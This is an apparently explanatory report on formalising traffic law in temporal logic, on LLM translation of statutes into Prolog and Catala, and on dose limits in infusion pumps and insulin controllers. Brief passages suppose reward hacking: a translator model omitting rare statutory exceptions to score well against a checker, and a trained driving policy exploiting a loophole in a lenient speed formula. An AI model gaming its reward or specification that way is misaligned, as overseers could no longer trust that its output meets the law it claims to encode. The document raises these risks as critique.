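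**Concretisation.** The next step is to restate the rule in ordinary language with the gaps filled in. Maierhofer and colleagues keep this step in words so that lawyers can compare it with the rules for human drivers. Their speed rule has four ceilings, all of which apply at once:

- the posted limit for the lane
- the maximum for the type of vehicle, such as 80 km/h for a truck
- the highest speed from which the car can stop within the range of its sensors
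- the highest speed from which it can slow down for an upcoming limit without braking abruptly

The last of these means that a car must already have slowed to 30 km/h when it reaches the sign. "Abruptly" here means braking harder than 2 metres per second squared, so a car doing 50 km/h has to start slowing at least 31 metres before the sign. The ceiling based on sensor range is a version of the duty to be able to stop within the distance one can see. In their tests, the researchers gave the sensors a range of 200 metres and set this ceiling at 180 km/h. Parts of the German motorway network have no posted limit, so 180 km/h would in effect become a car's speed limit there, although no legislature has enacted it.

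The formula needs predicates, which are yes-or-no statements a computer can evaluate, such as whether two cars share a lane or whether one is in front of the other. Some definitions have legal consequences. Maierhofer and colleagues apply the lower limit to a car that straddles two lanes with different speed limits, and they count a car as in congestion when at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. Esterle and colleagues needed a definition of dense traffic but found no values an autonomous vehicle could use, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

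Adverbs are particularly hard to turn into numbers. The German code allows overtaking only at a speed "substantially higher" than the other vehicle's. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. The code also lets drivers pass a slow queue on the right at a slightly higher speed, which Maierhofer and colleagues took to mean less than 20 km/h faster. A car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbour therefore counts as substantially faster in one encoding and only slightly faster in the other. The two numbers belong to different rules, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but few readers of the road code would expect them to overlap.

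**Formula.** Finally, the engineer joins the predicates together in temporal logic. The rule for the 30 km/h zone becomes

G(in zone ⇒ v ≤ 30)

G again means "at every moment", v is the speed in km/h, and the arrow means "implies". The part in brackets is false only when the car is in the zone and going faster than 30 km/h. Esterle and colleagues' software converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the predicates one time step at a time and flags the step at which a vehicle breaks the rule.

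Maierhofer and colleagues think this precision suits automated cars better than it suits people. They argue that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records its surroundings and can check the recording against a precise rule. Their argument is fair for rules about speed and distance, but weaker where the law is vague because legislators wanted judges to weigh the circumstances.

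### How far a car breaks a rule

A yes-or-no formula for a 30 km/h limit gives the same result, a violation, at 31 km/h and at 90 km/h. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule, which logicians call robustness. For "v ≤ 30" at a single moment, robustness is 30 − v, which is positive when the car is under the limit and negative when it is over.

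Larger formulas combine these margins step by step. "At every moment" takes the smallest margin in the trace, because the rule must hold even at the worst moment, and "at some moment" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

For the five readings above, the margins are 2, −1, −4, −1 and 1. The smallest is −4, so the car broke the rule by 4 km/h. Esterle and colleagues note that such measures might help where a system has to relax a rule, since a planner can then choose a small violation over a large one. The measure doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a car that touches 34 km/h for one second scores −4, the same as one that holds 34 for an hour. It doesn't count offences either, so a ticketing system would still need a separate rule for that.

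Temporal logic can express the lenient encoding too. "Never above 33 for two seconds at a stretch" becomes

G(F[0,2](v ≤ 33))

F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two seconds", so the whole formula requires that whenever the speed exceeds 33 km/h, it must return to 33 or below within two seconds. The same five readings satisfy this formula with a robustness of +2, or 2 km/h to spare, although they break the earlier encoding of the speed limit by 4 km/h.

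The lenient formula also has a loophole, because a car could drive at 38 km/h and slow to 33 every two seconds without violating it. Few human drivers would drive this way, but a policy trained with a penalty for breaking the formula might well learn to.

### Exceptions

Esterle and colleagues handle exceptions by negating them and adding them to the premise. With an exemption for emergency vehicles, the rule for the zone becomes

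G((in zone ∧ ¬emergency) ⇒ v ≤ 30)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For an ambulance on a mission the premise is false, so the formula holds whatever the speed, and the trace that peaks at 34 is no longer a violation. Brussels's exemption fits this pattern well, while Britain's would need a much less obvious predicate.

Exceptions can have exceptions. German drivers may not pass on the right, except in acceleration lanes, in lanes that branch off the main road, in dense traffic and in built-up areas, and the exception for built-up areas doesn't apply on motorways. The premise is therefore

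¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬diverging lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)

where ∨ means "or". The brackets matter. By the usual convention "and" binds more tightly than "or", so without the brackets the premise would be true on every motorway, and drivers there would lose the exception for dense traffic. A typing slip of two characters would have changed the law.

Some exceptions apply only for a limited time. If another car cuts in just ahead, a driver who was keeping a safe distance no longer is, through no fault of their own. Maierhofer and colleagues use an operator that refers to past times to suspend the safe-distance rule for that driver if the cut-in began within the last three seconds. The three seconds are a setting in their software, so another developer could allow one second or five.

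Careful legal analysis sometimes reveals contradictions in the law. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues note that the road code doesn't make this "zipper merge" an exception to the right of way, so the two rules contradict each other at some junctions. They suggest clarifying this in a future version of the code.

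Other formal languages have a procedure for such conflicts. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes in which the programmer states a general rule and lists its exceptions. If no exception applies, the program returns the general answer. If exactly one applies, it returns that exception's answer, and if two or more apply, it reports a conflict. Suppose a town has a general limit of 50, with exceptions of 30 in a school zone and 40 at roadworks. For roadworks inside the school zone, the program would return an error. This would not help a car already on the road, but if the error appeared months earlier, someone could still ask the town which limit it meant. The paper reports that formalising the French rules on family benefits in Catala exposed a bug in the official software.

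### Turning a "sufficient" distance into metres

The road code requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, so that they can stop safely if it brakes suddenly. Although this is a standard, its physical purpose is clear, which makes it a good candidate for a formula. The best-known formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

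Their formula assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind doesn't react at once and even speeds up during its response time, then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The required gap is the distance the rear car covers before it stops, minus the distance the front car covers:

gap = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking the rear car guarantees, and b_f is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

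Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car accelerates at 2 for 1 second before it starts to brake. If the rear car then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared, the required gap is 13.9 + 1 + 31.6 − 12.1, or about 34 metres. If it brakes at no less than 6, the third term falls to 21 metres and the gap to about 24.

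Maierhofer and colleagues use a similar but simpler formula, without the acceleration term. In their tests, they assume a computer's quick reactions and very strong brakes, so the gap is far smaller.

| Settings | Response time (s) | Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 4 | 8 | 34 m |
| Less cautious | 1 | 6 | 8 | 24 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 4.6 m |

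The same words in the road code can therefore require a gap of 34 metres or one of less than 5, depending entirely on the assumptions, as with stopping distances in fog. If a designer optimistically assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the car keeps a gap of 24 metres, but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², then in the worst case the gap is 10 metres too short. A very cautious assumption also causes problems, because a 34-metre gap in city traffic encourages other drivers to cut in, and the car must fall back each time.

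Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove that a car following at the required distance will not hit the car ahead, provided both stay within the assumed bounds. But someone has to choose those bounds, and a court could still decide that they were too generous for the conditions.

### Checking the formulas against human drivers

Formal rules can also be checked against recordings of ordinary traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from a dataset filmed by drones above German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, 78% obeyed the speed rule and only 37% obeyed all eight. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so the share of drivers who obey every rule for a whole journey is presumably much lower.

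Such figures are hard to interpret because drivers may be breaking the law or the formula may be stricter than the law courts apply, and the recordings alone cannot show which is true. High scores can also mislead. Every vehicle obeyed the rules against stopping, reversing and turning round, but nobody in the recordings attempted any of these, so the test was unlikely to reveal a mistake in those formulas.

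Esterle and colleagues used a different dataset of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The team found many more distance violations than an earlier study had, and attributed the difference to including a one-second reaction time in the formula.

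They also used the recordings to find errors in their predicates, reasoning that if nearly everyone seems to be breaking a rule, the formalisation is probably wrong. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but a developer who keeps adjusting a speed rule until most drivers pass it will eventually have encoded how people drive, including their speeding, instead of the legal limit.

### Translation by language models

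This work takes experts a long time, and a country's traffic law contains many rules. Large language models can read a rule and write code, so researchers have begun to use them for the translation.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twenty rules about one road marking, the solid white line. The rules came from German court decisions translated into English. One forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane to overtake where there is such a line, and another lets them cross the line when it marks the edge of the carriageway. The target language was Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules.

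Their method takes the model through four stages within a single prompt:

1. The model identifies who is acting, what the action is, under what conditions, whether the rule commands, forbids or permits it, and any exceptions.
2. It describes the scene in plain words, including facts that the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates traffic going in opposite directions.
3. It converts the description into Prolog, reusing a list of 60 existing predicates where possible.
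4. It sets out the result in a fixed format with a short explanation, so that a person can trace each part of the code back to the rule.

The scene description is the most interesting stage. A rule against crossing a line relies on the reader knowing what is on the other side. A translation that leaves this out may be valid Prolog but never apply to a real situation.

The researchers compared this method with two simpler prompts, each with nineteen worked examples. One prompt used the rules in their original wording, and the other used a simplified, more regular English. All three methods ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and people graded the output.

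| Method | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four-stage prompt | 15 |
| Examples, original wording | 12 |
| Examples, simplified English | 11 |

The four-stage prompt got four rules right that the simpler prompt, with examples in the original wording, got wrong, and it got one wrong that the simpler prompt got right. On such a short test, a difference that small could easily be chance. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-4.1, so the error rates are weak evidence of what the best current systems would achieve, but the kinds of error are more informative.

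Some errors were logical. In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the simpler prompt produced "and" where the rule had "or". Another rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and all three methods failed to connect the narrow lane with the ban. Prolog also has no built-in way to express "until", so an instruction to stop until the light turns green tended to be translated as a prohibition with no end. Temporal logic would suit such rules better. The translations also often did not specify which of two conflicting rules should prevail.

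All three methods also failed on two unusual rules. Under one, crossing the line is not in itself a breach of the ban on overtaking. Under the other, a pedestrian crossing the road is entitled to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. These rules settle how other rules apply and what people may rely on, rather than telling a driver what to do, so they have no obvious place in a scheme built around commands, prohibitions and permissions.

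When a rule contained a vague phrase, the model often turned it into a predicate such as "safe distance" without giving a number. Zin and colleagues treat this as a limitation, since the code can't run until someone defines the predicate. It may also be the right behaviour, because choosing a number such as 24 metres is a policy decision, and a reader might not notice if it were made during translation.

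### Training a translator against a verifier

Heydari and Leowald propose to go further and train a language model specifically for this work. Their proposal concerns law in general, and they have not yet compared it with other systems. They borrow the idea from mathematics, where a model writes a proof, a small and reliable program checks it, and the result serves as the reward in training. Because checking is automatic, the model can train on far more problems than people could mark.

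In the legal version, the model translates a statute into an extended form of Catala. A checker then makes sure that each operation applies to the right kind of value, which rules out comparing a speed with a date, for example. It also looks for inputs that produce no answer or conflicting answers, and tests conditions that must always hold, such as that a tax bill is never negative. A program gets full marks if it passes these checks and a set of worked examples, partial marks if it is well formed but fails a required condition, and no marks if it is not well formed.

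Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment on French tax law as evidence that the translation step is feasible. GPT-4.1 produced syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time, but a syntactically valid program can still contain the wrong tax rate.

Heydari and Leowald argue that a model cannot game this kind of reward, because the checker never certifies an invalid program. This is true of the properties the checker tests. In mathematics, someone has usually already written the statement to be proved in formal language, so any valid proof will do. But here the model writes the formal statement itself, and it could earn a high reward by leaving out a rare exception that none of the worked examples covers, since a simpler program has fewer ways to fail. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge the underlying problem, which they call the specification gap, and would also score each program on whether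 its structure matches the statute and whether a translation back into ordinary language matches the original.

### What a checker can confirm

Once a rule has been written as a formula, the most basic thing a computer can check is whether a particular case complies with it. Computer scientists call this model checking. *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023) applies it to EU Regulation 561, which limits how long lorry drivers may drive without rest. A driver's record becomes a string of letters, with d for driving, w for other work and r for rest, so "dddwrr" is three units of driving, one of other work and two of rest. The regulation becomes a logical formula, and the driver has complied if the string satisfies it.

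A checker can also test whether anyone could obey the law at all, which for the regulation means finding at least one legal string. Traffic rules can fail this test. German law forbids driving so slowly that one impedes traffic without good reason, and Maierhofer and colleagues encode this as a minimum speed 54 km/h below the lowest of the car's speed ceilings. If they had measured from the posted limit instead, a car on an empty road with a limit of 130 km/h, in fog that makes anything above 50 unsafe, would have to drive faster than 76 and no faster than 50. A consistency check would find this contradiction before any car drove in such fog. Measuring from the lowest ceiling avoids it, because fog then lowers the minimum along with the maximum.

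Proofs can also cover physical claims. Rizaldi and colleagues, whose work both Munich groups drew on, used a theorem prover to verify a safe-distance rule. Such a proof covers every combination of speeds and gaps, which no amount of test driving could do, but it applies only to cars that brake as the formula assumes.

None of these checks shows that the formula means what the law means. For example, a sign might set a limit of 30 km/h from 22:00 to 06:00 so that residents can sleep, and an engineer might swap the two times when encoding it. The formula then limits cars to 30 km/h during the day and allows 50 at night. It is well formed, gives exactly one limit for every minute of the day, and any car can comply with it. A proof that a particular car never violates the formula would be valid, but the car could still keep residents awake by driving at 50 km/h at night. The checker can't detect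 the mistake because it has only the formula and can't compare it with the sign.

Someone has to compare the formula with the legal text. To make this easier, Heydari and Leowald suggest printing each passage of the statute next to the code that implements it, so that lawyers can review them paragraph by paragraph. They also suggest automatically generating many test inputs to cover unusual combinations, although someone still has to know the right answer for each. Worked examples are the most direct check. A single case, such as a car doing 40 at 23:00, exposes the swapped times if whoever labeled it a violation read the sign correctly. If a language model writes both the formula and the examples, it may misread the sign the same way twice, so the examples should come from someone else.

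## How dose limits are encoded in pumps, prescribing software and insulin controllers

A "maximum dose" is usually several numbers that apply together, whereas a speed limit is one number that applies in certain places. The American label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, allows an adult 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Software that checks only one of these limits will approve doses that break the other. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit user who asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The language model GPT-4o-mini approved this because the total came to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum, although each dose was twice the single-dose limit.

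### What a dose limit has to specify

Even a daily total needs a definition of a day. Suppose someone takes 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol at 10:00, 16:00 and 22:00 on Monday, and wants another 1,000 mg at 04:00 on Tuesday, six hours after the last dose. A program that resets the total at midnight will allow the dose, but a program that adds up the previous 24 hours will count 3,000 mg and block the dose until 10:00. The label's limit is the second kind, written in temporal logic as G(D ≤ 3,000), where D is the milligrams taken in the last 24 hours.

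Hospital drugs need more detail than this.

| What the encoding must specify | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Drug and product | Two cold remedies both contain paracetamol, and each passes its own check |
| Route | A dose meant for a vein goes into the space around the spinal cord |
| Units | Milligrams in place of micrograms give a thousandfold overdose |
| Per kilogram or absolute | A 70 kg adult's limit is wrong by a factor of 70 |
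| Rate, single dose and interval | The daily total is acceptable, but the patient receives it all at once |
| Cumulative total and its period | The count restarts at midnight |
| Kidney function | The drug builds up in a patient who clears it slowly |
| Age | A newborn gets a limit meant for older children |
| Care area | A general ward gets limits meant for intensive care |

Some of these facts are themselves the result of a calculation. Doctors often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

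clearance in ml per minute = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg per dl)

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. For an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5, the formula gives a clearance of 33. If the software instead uses the ideal weight for his height, say 50 kg, the clearance is 28. If a drug's maximum dose halves below a clearance of 30, he may have the full dose under the first calculation but only half of it under the second.

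### One infusion from order to pump

Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, describe how a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki set the limits in its infusion pumps. One of the drugs was fentanyl, a strong opioid. For a baby weighing 3.5 kg, an infusion goes through these steps:

1. A doctor orders 1 microgram per kilogram per hour. Prescribing software can check this against the usual range, which is 0.5 to 2 for a baby born at 37 weeks or later.
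2. The electronic health record multiplies the order by the baby's weight, giving 3.5 micrograms per hour, and divides by the concentration in the syringe, 5 micrograms per ml. The result is 0.7 ml per hour.
3. A nurse selects fentanyl and its concentration from the pump's drug library, enters the baby's weight and then enters 0.7 ml per hour.
4. The pump checks the rate against the library's upper limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, which for this baby is 1.54 ml per hour. The rate is below the limit, so the infusion starts without an alert.

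The researchers got 2.2 by multiplying the highest usual dose by 1.1, which leaves doctors some room to round. A limit set this way catches large errors more reliably than small ones and protects patients on low doses the least.

| Ordered dose | Upper limit | Largest multiple of the order that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl, 2 micrograms/kg/h | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Fentanyl, 1 microgram/kg/h | 2.2 | 2.2 |
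| Fentanyl, 0.5 micrograms/kg/h | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Dopamine, 2 micrograms/kg/min | 16.5 | 8.25 |

If the nurse accidentally doubled the fentanyl rate in the example to 1.4 ml per hour, the pump would accept the rate without an alert. It would also allow 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour for a premature baby, whose usual maximum is 1, because the library had the same limit for both groups.

Kuitunen and colleagues tested the limits before the unit used them. They based their test errors on 21 reports of wrong infusion rates from the unit, which included six misplaced decimal points, three in orders and three in pump programming. Two researchers programmed the pumps for imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The pumps gave no alerts for the 32 correct doses, but they did for all 32 tenfold errors and for 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors. When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs,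 the pump gave an alert in only 24 of 98 cases, because a rate that is wrong for one drug is often normal for another.

Some hospitals connect the health record to the pump, so that the order sets the rate directly and the nurse only confirms it. *Beyond Human Error* (2026), a review of medication safety in intensive care, cites reductions of 15.4% to 54.8% in administration errors from such connections. These connections remove typing errors at step 3, but a misplaced decimal point in the doctor's order would still reach the pump, so the limit at step 4 is still needed.

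### Soft limits, hard limits and basic mode

The pump software that makes these checks is called a dose error reduction system. Its drug library has separate sections for different care areas, so the same drug can have one limit in intensive care and another on a general ward. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), a safety alert from the body that accredits many American hospitals, recommends that two people independently check the units, concentration and limits in each entry. It also advises hospitals to restrict the number of concentrations they stock, so that nurses have fewer chances to select the wrong one.

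Software can also limit how quickly a dose changes. A pump with this feature alerts a nurse who changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step. This could catch a tenfold error that a fixed upper limit would miss because the starting dose was low.

A nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but after a hard limit must either enter a permitted dose or start again outside the library, in the pump's basic mode. In basic mode, the nurse enters only a flow rate and a volume. This is useful for drugs that the library doesn't contain, but the pump has no drug name and so no limit to apply. A hard limit therefore blocks a dose only while the nurse is using the library. The Joint Commission's alert opens with a nurse who enters a wrong rate outside the library and seriously injures a patient. The Joint Commission urges hospitals to make library use an expected practice,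 though its accreditation standards don't require it.

The Helsinki researchers used only soft limits, because babies in intensive care sometimes need more than the usual maximum. Hard limits are safer for errors too large to be deliberate. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pumps at a hospital in Bogotá blocked an attempt to give 200 mg per hour of the sedative midazolam, where the hard limit was 15. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The 280 was almost certainly a typing error, but the 0.9 may have been a deliberate choice for a patient in severe shock. A soft limit at 0.8 and a higher hard limit would have let staff confirm the 0.9 while still blocking the 280.

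### What happened when hospitals added hard limits

Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues studied the effect of hard limits for vasopressors, the group of drugs that includes noradrenaline, in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017). They examined 65,680 pump entries from five hospitals in one network, 19,377 made before the hospitals introduced upper hard limits and 46,303 after.

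| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that set off an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Effective alerts, which led nurses to correct the entry, rose from about 11 to about 15 per 1,000 entries, even though there were fewer alerts overall. Some of this improvement probably comes from the hard limits themselves, because nurses cannot simply confirm a dose outside a hard limit. The study had no comparison group, so training or other changes during those 14 months could also have contributed.

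Hard limits also stop some very large overdoses. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit over three years. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at up to 29 times that maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five looked like nurses temporarily raising the rate to fill the tubing, which could take an hour at the normal rate. A count of blocked doses therefore includes some that no patient would have received.

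### Alert fatigue

Nurses override most soft alerts. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Souza, Mourad and their colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Pumps issued 33 alerts for every 100 infusions run with the drug library, and nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden. Most alerts were for a large change in the infusion rate, and nurses overrode nearly 98% of these.

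Override rates can be high even when nurses are careful. When a patient's blood pressure is falling, a nurse may need to raise the vasopressor dose several times in a few minutes, and each large increase can set off another alert. A nurse who gets used to pressing "confirm" may then do the same when the alert is right, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Average alert rates also understate the problem for some nurses. In the study by Melton and colleagues, only about 4% of infusion starts produced an alert, but one patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in one month. Among infusions that produced any alerts, 17% produced 4 to 34 each. A nurse caring for such a patient would see far more alerts than other nurses and have much more reason to stop reading them.

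Staff can also avoid alerts by using basic mode, and hospitals vary greatly in how often this happens.

| Study | Setting | Infusions in basic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | 90 institutions, 2014–2020 | 4% |
| Melton and colleagues | One neonatal unit, 2014–2016 | 13% |
| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues | Five adult intensive care units, 2023 | 34% |

Some of this use is due to gaps in the library. Nurses in the neonatal unit told Melton and colleagues that it lacked many of the intravenous fluids they needed. There is some evidence that improving the library helps. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital where staff used the library for only 46% of infusions. Updating the library increased its use and reduced alerts more than any other measure the hospital tried.

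### Corrected doses and patient harm

Most of these studies count alerts and corrected entries, which pumps record automatically. Souza and colleagues found one "good catch" for every 34.5 infusions, but their definition includes every hard-limit alert and every soft alert after which the nurse changed the programming. The logs don't show whether the original dose was a mistake, whether it would have hurt anyone, or what happened to patients whose nurses overrode an alert.

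Some researchers have asked experts to judge how much harm the blocked doses could have done. In *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit*, the pumps intercepted 92 programming errors, 49% of which could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences. The pumps therefore probably prevented some injuries, although another nurse might have noticed some of the errors before they caused harm.

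*A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) reports the most direct test, which found no clear benefit from the pumps' decision support. The trial alternated periods with the support on and off on cardiac surgery units, covering 744 admissions. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the support on and 2.03 with it off, a difference that could easily be chance. There were 11 preventable injuries with the support on and 14 with it off, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Staff bypassed the drug library 25% of the time, which the researchers thought partly explained the result. The trial took place in 2002, so it is weak evidence about modern pumps with well-maintained libraries.

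Later observational evidence is more favourable but harder to interpret. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, describe an Australian study in which administration errors fell from 16.6% to 8.1% after pharmacists began annotating medication charts, and then to 3.9% after smart pumps were introduced. Fewer errors may not mean much less harm. Schnock, Dykes and Albert (2017), in *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*, observed nurses at work and found at least one error in 60% of infusions, but harm was rare. Many of the errors involved missing labels or the rules for changing tubing, which a dose limit cannot affect.

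A limit also cannot detect a dose that is wrong for the patient but normal for the drug. The study protocol *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs. The survey's researchers estimated that smart pumps without a connection to the prescribing system would have prevented only one of these errors. Hard limits very probably prevent some rare, extreme overdoses, but nobody has measured how many injuries or deaths they prevent.

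### Limits on an insulin controller

Unlike an infusion pump, an automated insulin controller sets doses itself, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. It is for people whose bodies make too little insulin or respond poorly to it. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which may lead to seizures or unconsciousness. A fixed cap on each dose is not enough to prevent this, because insulin keeps working for hours, the pump cannot remove it, and many small doses can add up.

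*Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* shows one way to write the limits. The controller uses model predictive control, which means that it predicts glucose under various insulin plans, delivers the first step of the best plan and then calculates again. During the day, it can deliver at most four times the user's basal rate, the steady background supply of insulin. It must also take account of "insulin on board", the insulin from earlier doses that is still active:

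insulin needed = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor

maximum dose = insulin needed − insulin on board + basal dose

The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin produces. If the insulin on board already covers the need, the maximum is the basal dose alone.

A hypothetical user has a glucose level of 200 mg/dl, a target of 110 and a correction factor of 45, so they need 2 units of insulin. Their basal rate is 1 unit per hour, or 0.08 units per five-minute step, so the daytime cap is 0.33 units per step.

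| Insulin on board | Limit from the daytime cap | Limit from insulin on board | Most the pump may deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 units | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 units | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 units | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The controller can always deliver less than the maximum, or nothing. The limit tightens as active insulin builds up, even if glucose hasn't started to fall. Without this limit, a controller might keep adding insulin while glucose stayed high and cause severe hypoglycemia two hours later.

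Other designs put this limit in a separate safety layer. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) proposes adjusting the limit in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the period after a meal. Such a layer is a run-time filter, so it could also be used with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

An insulin controller also needs a lower glucose limit at which it stops delivering insulin. In the protocol for the trial *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the controller stops insulin when sensor glucose is at or below 4.3 mmol/l (77 mg/dl), or is falling rapidly. In a related trial for children, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the pump also had its own backup, initially set to stop insulin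 at 3.9 mmol/l if the pump lost contact with the controller.

Stopping earlier would be better because insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave volunteers too much basal insulin. An algorithm suspended delivery for 90 minutes whenever it predicted that glucose would fall below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes. This prevented 56% of the lows. The rest occurred despite the suspension, which is a good reason to limit insulin on board as well.

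A controller that stops receiving glucose readings can't apply most of these rules. Under the trial protocols, the pump returns to a preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes. The commercial Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without data and then gives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, according to a regulatory summary published by Innolitics.

The safe fallback depends on the drug. A person with diabetes can usually manage without insulin for an hour or so, but a patient in shock may die if a vasopressor stops for a few minutes. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (2026), which tests automatic control in computer, benchtop and animal models, therefore suggests a "safe mode" in which the pump continues at a fixed rate within set limits and sounds a loud alarm.

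Commercial controllers also adapt to the person wearing them, and designers can limit how quickly they do so. The MiniMed 780G updates its estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity only once every 24 hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, so an afternoon of unusual readings can't repeatedly change the estimate. Users can also make a controller more cautious. The "Ease off" setting in CamAPS FX, which is useful before exercise, for example, raises the glucose target and stops insulin when glucose is below 7.7 mmol/l.

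### What US regulators require of insulin controllers

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets conditions, called "special controls", that every device of this type must meet. The US rules for these devices do not include a maximum dose. The manufacturer must provide clinical data from realistic use, show that ordinary users can operate the device safely, and trace each identified hazard to a tested safeguard. The controller must remain safe when it loses contact with the pump or sensor, and when it receives data outside the specified range. It must also keep a record of its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.

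Many of these requirements include the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA". In legal terms they are standards, and they leave the manufacturer to propose the numbers. This makes sense for insulin, because a dose that one adult needs at breakfast could kill a small child. Because the regulation doesn't contain a device's limits, anyone who wants to know them has to look at its design or manual.

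The first controller authorised under this scheme was Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019. In a randomised trial published that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sue Brown and colleagues gave the system to 112 people with type 1 diabetes, while 56 others used a sensor and a pump without automatic control. Over six months, Control-IQ users spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, and slightly less time with low glucose. The comparison group stayed at 59% in the target range. The trial is good evidence that the controller improved glucose levels, but it could not show whether the controller prevented rare emergencies, because no one in either group had a severe low. MobiHealthNews reported that the FDA, when it authorised the system, warned that insulin could still be calculated and delivered incorrectly.

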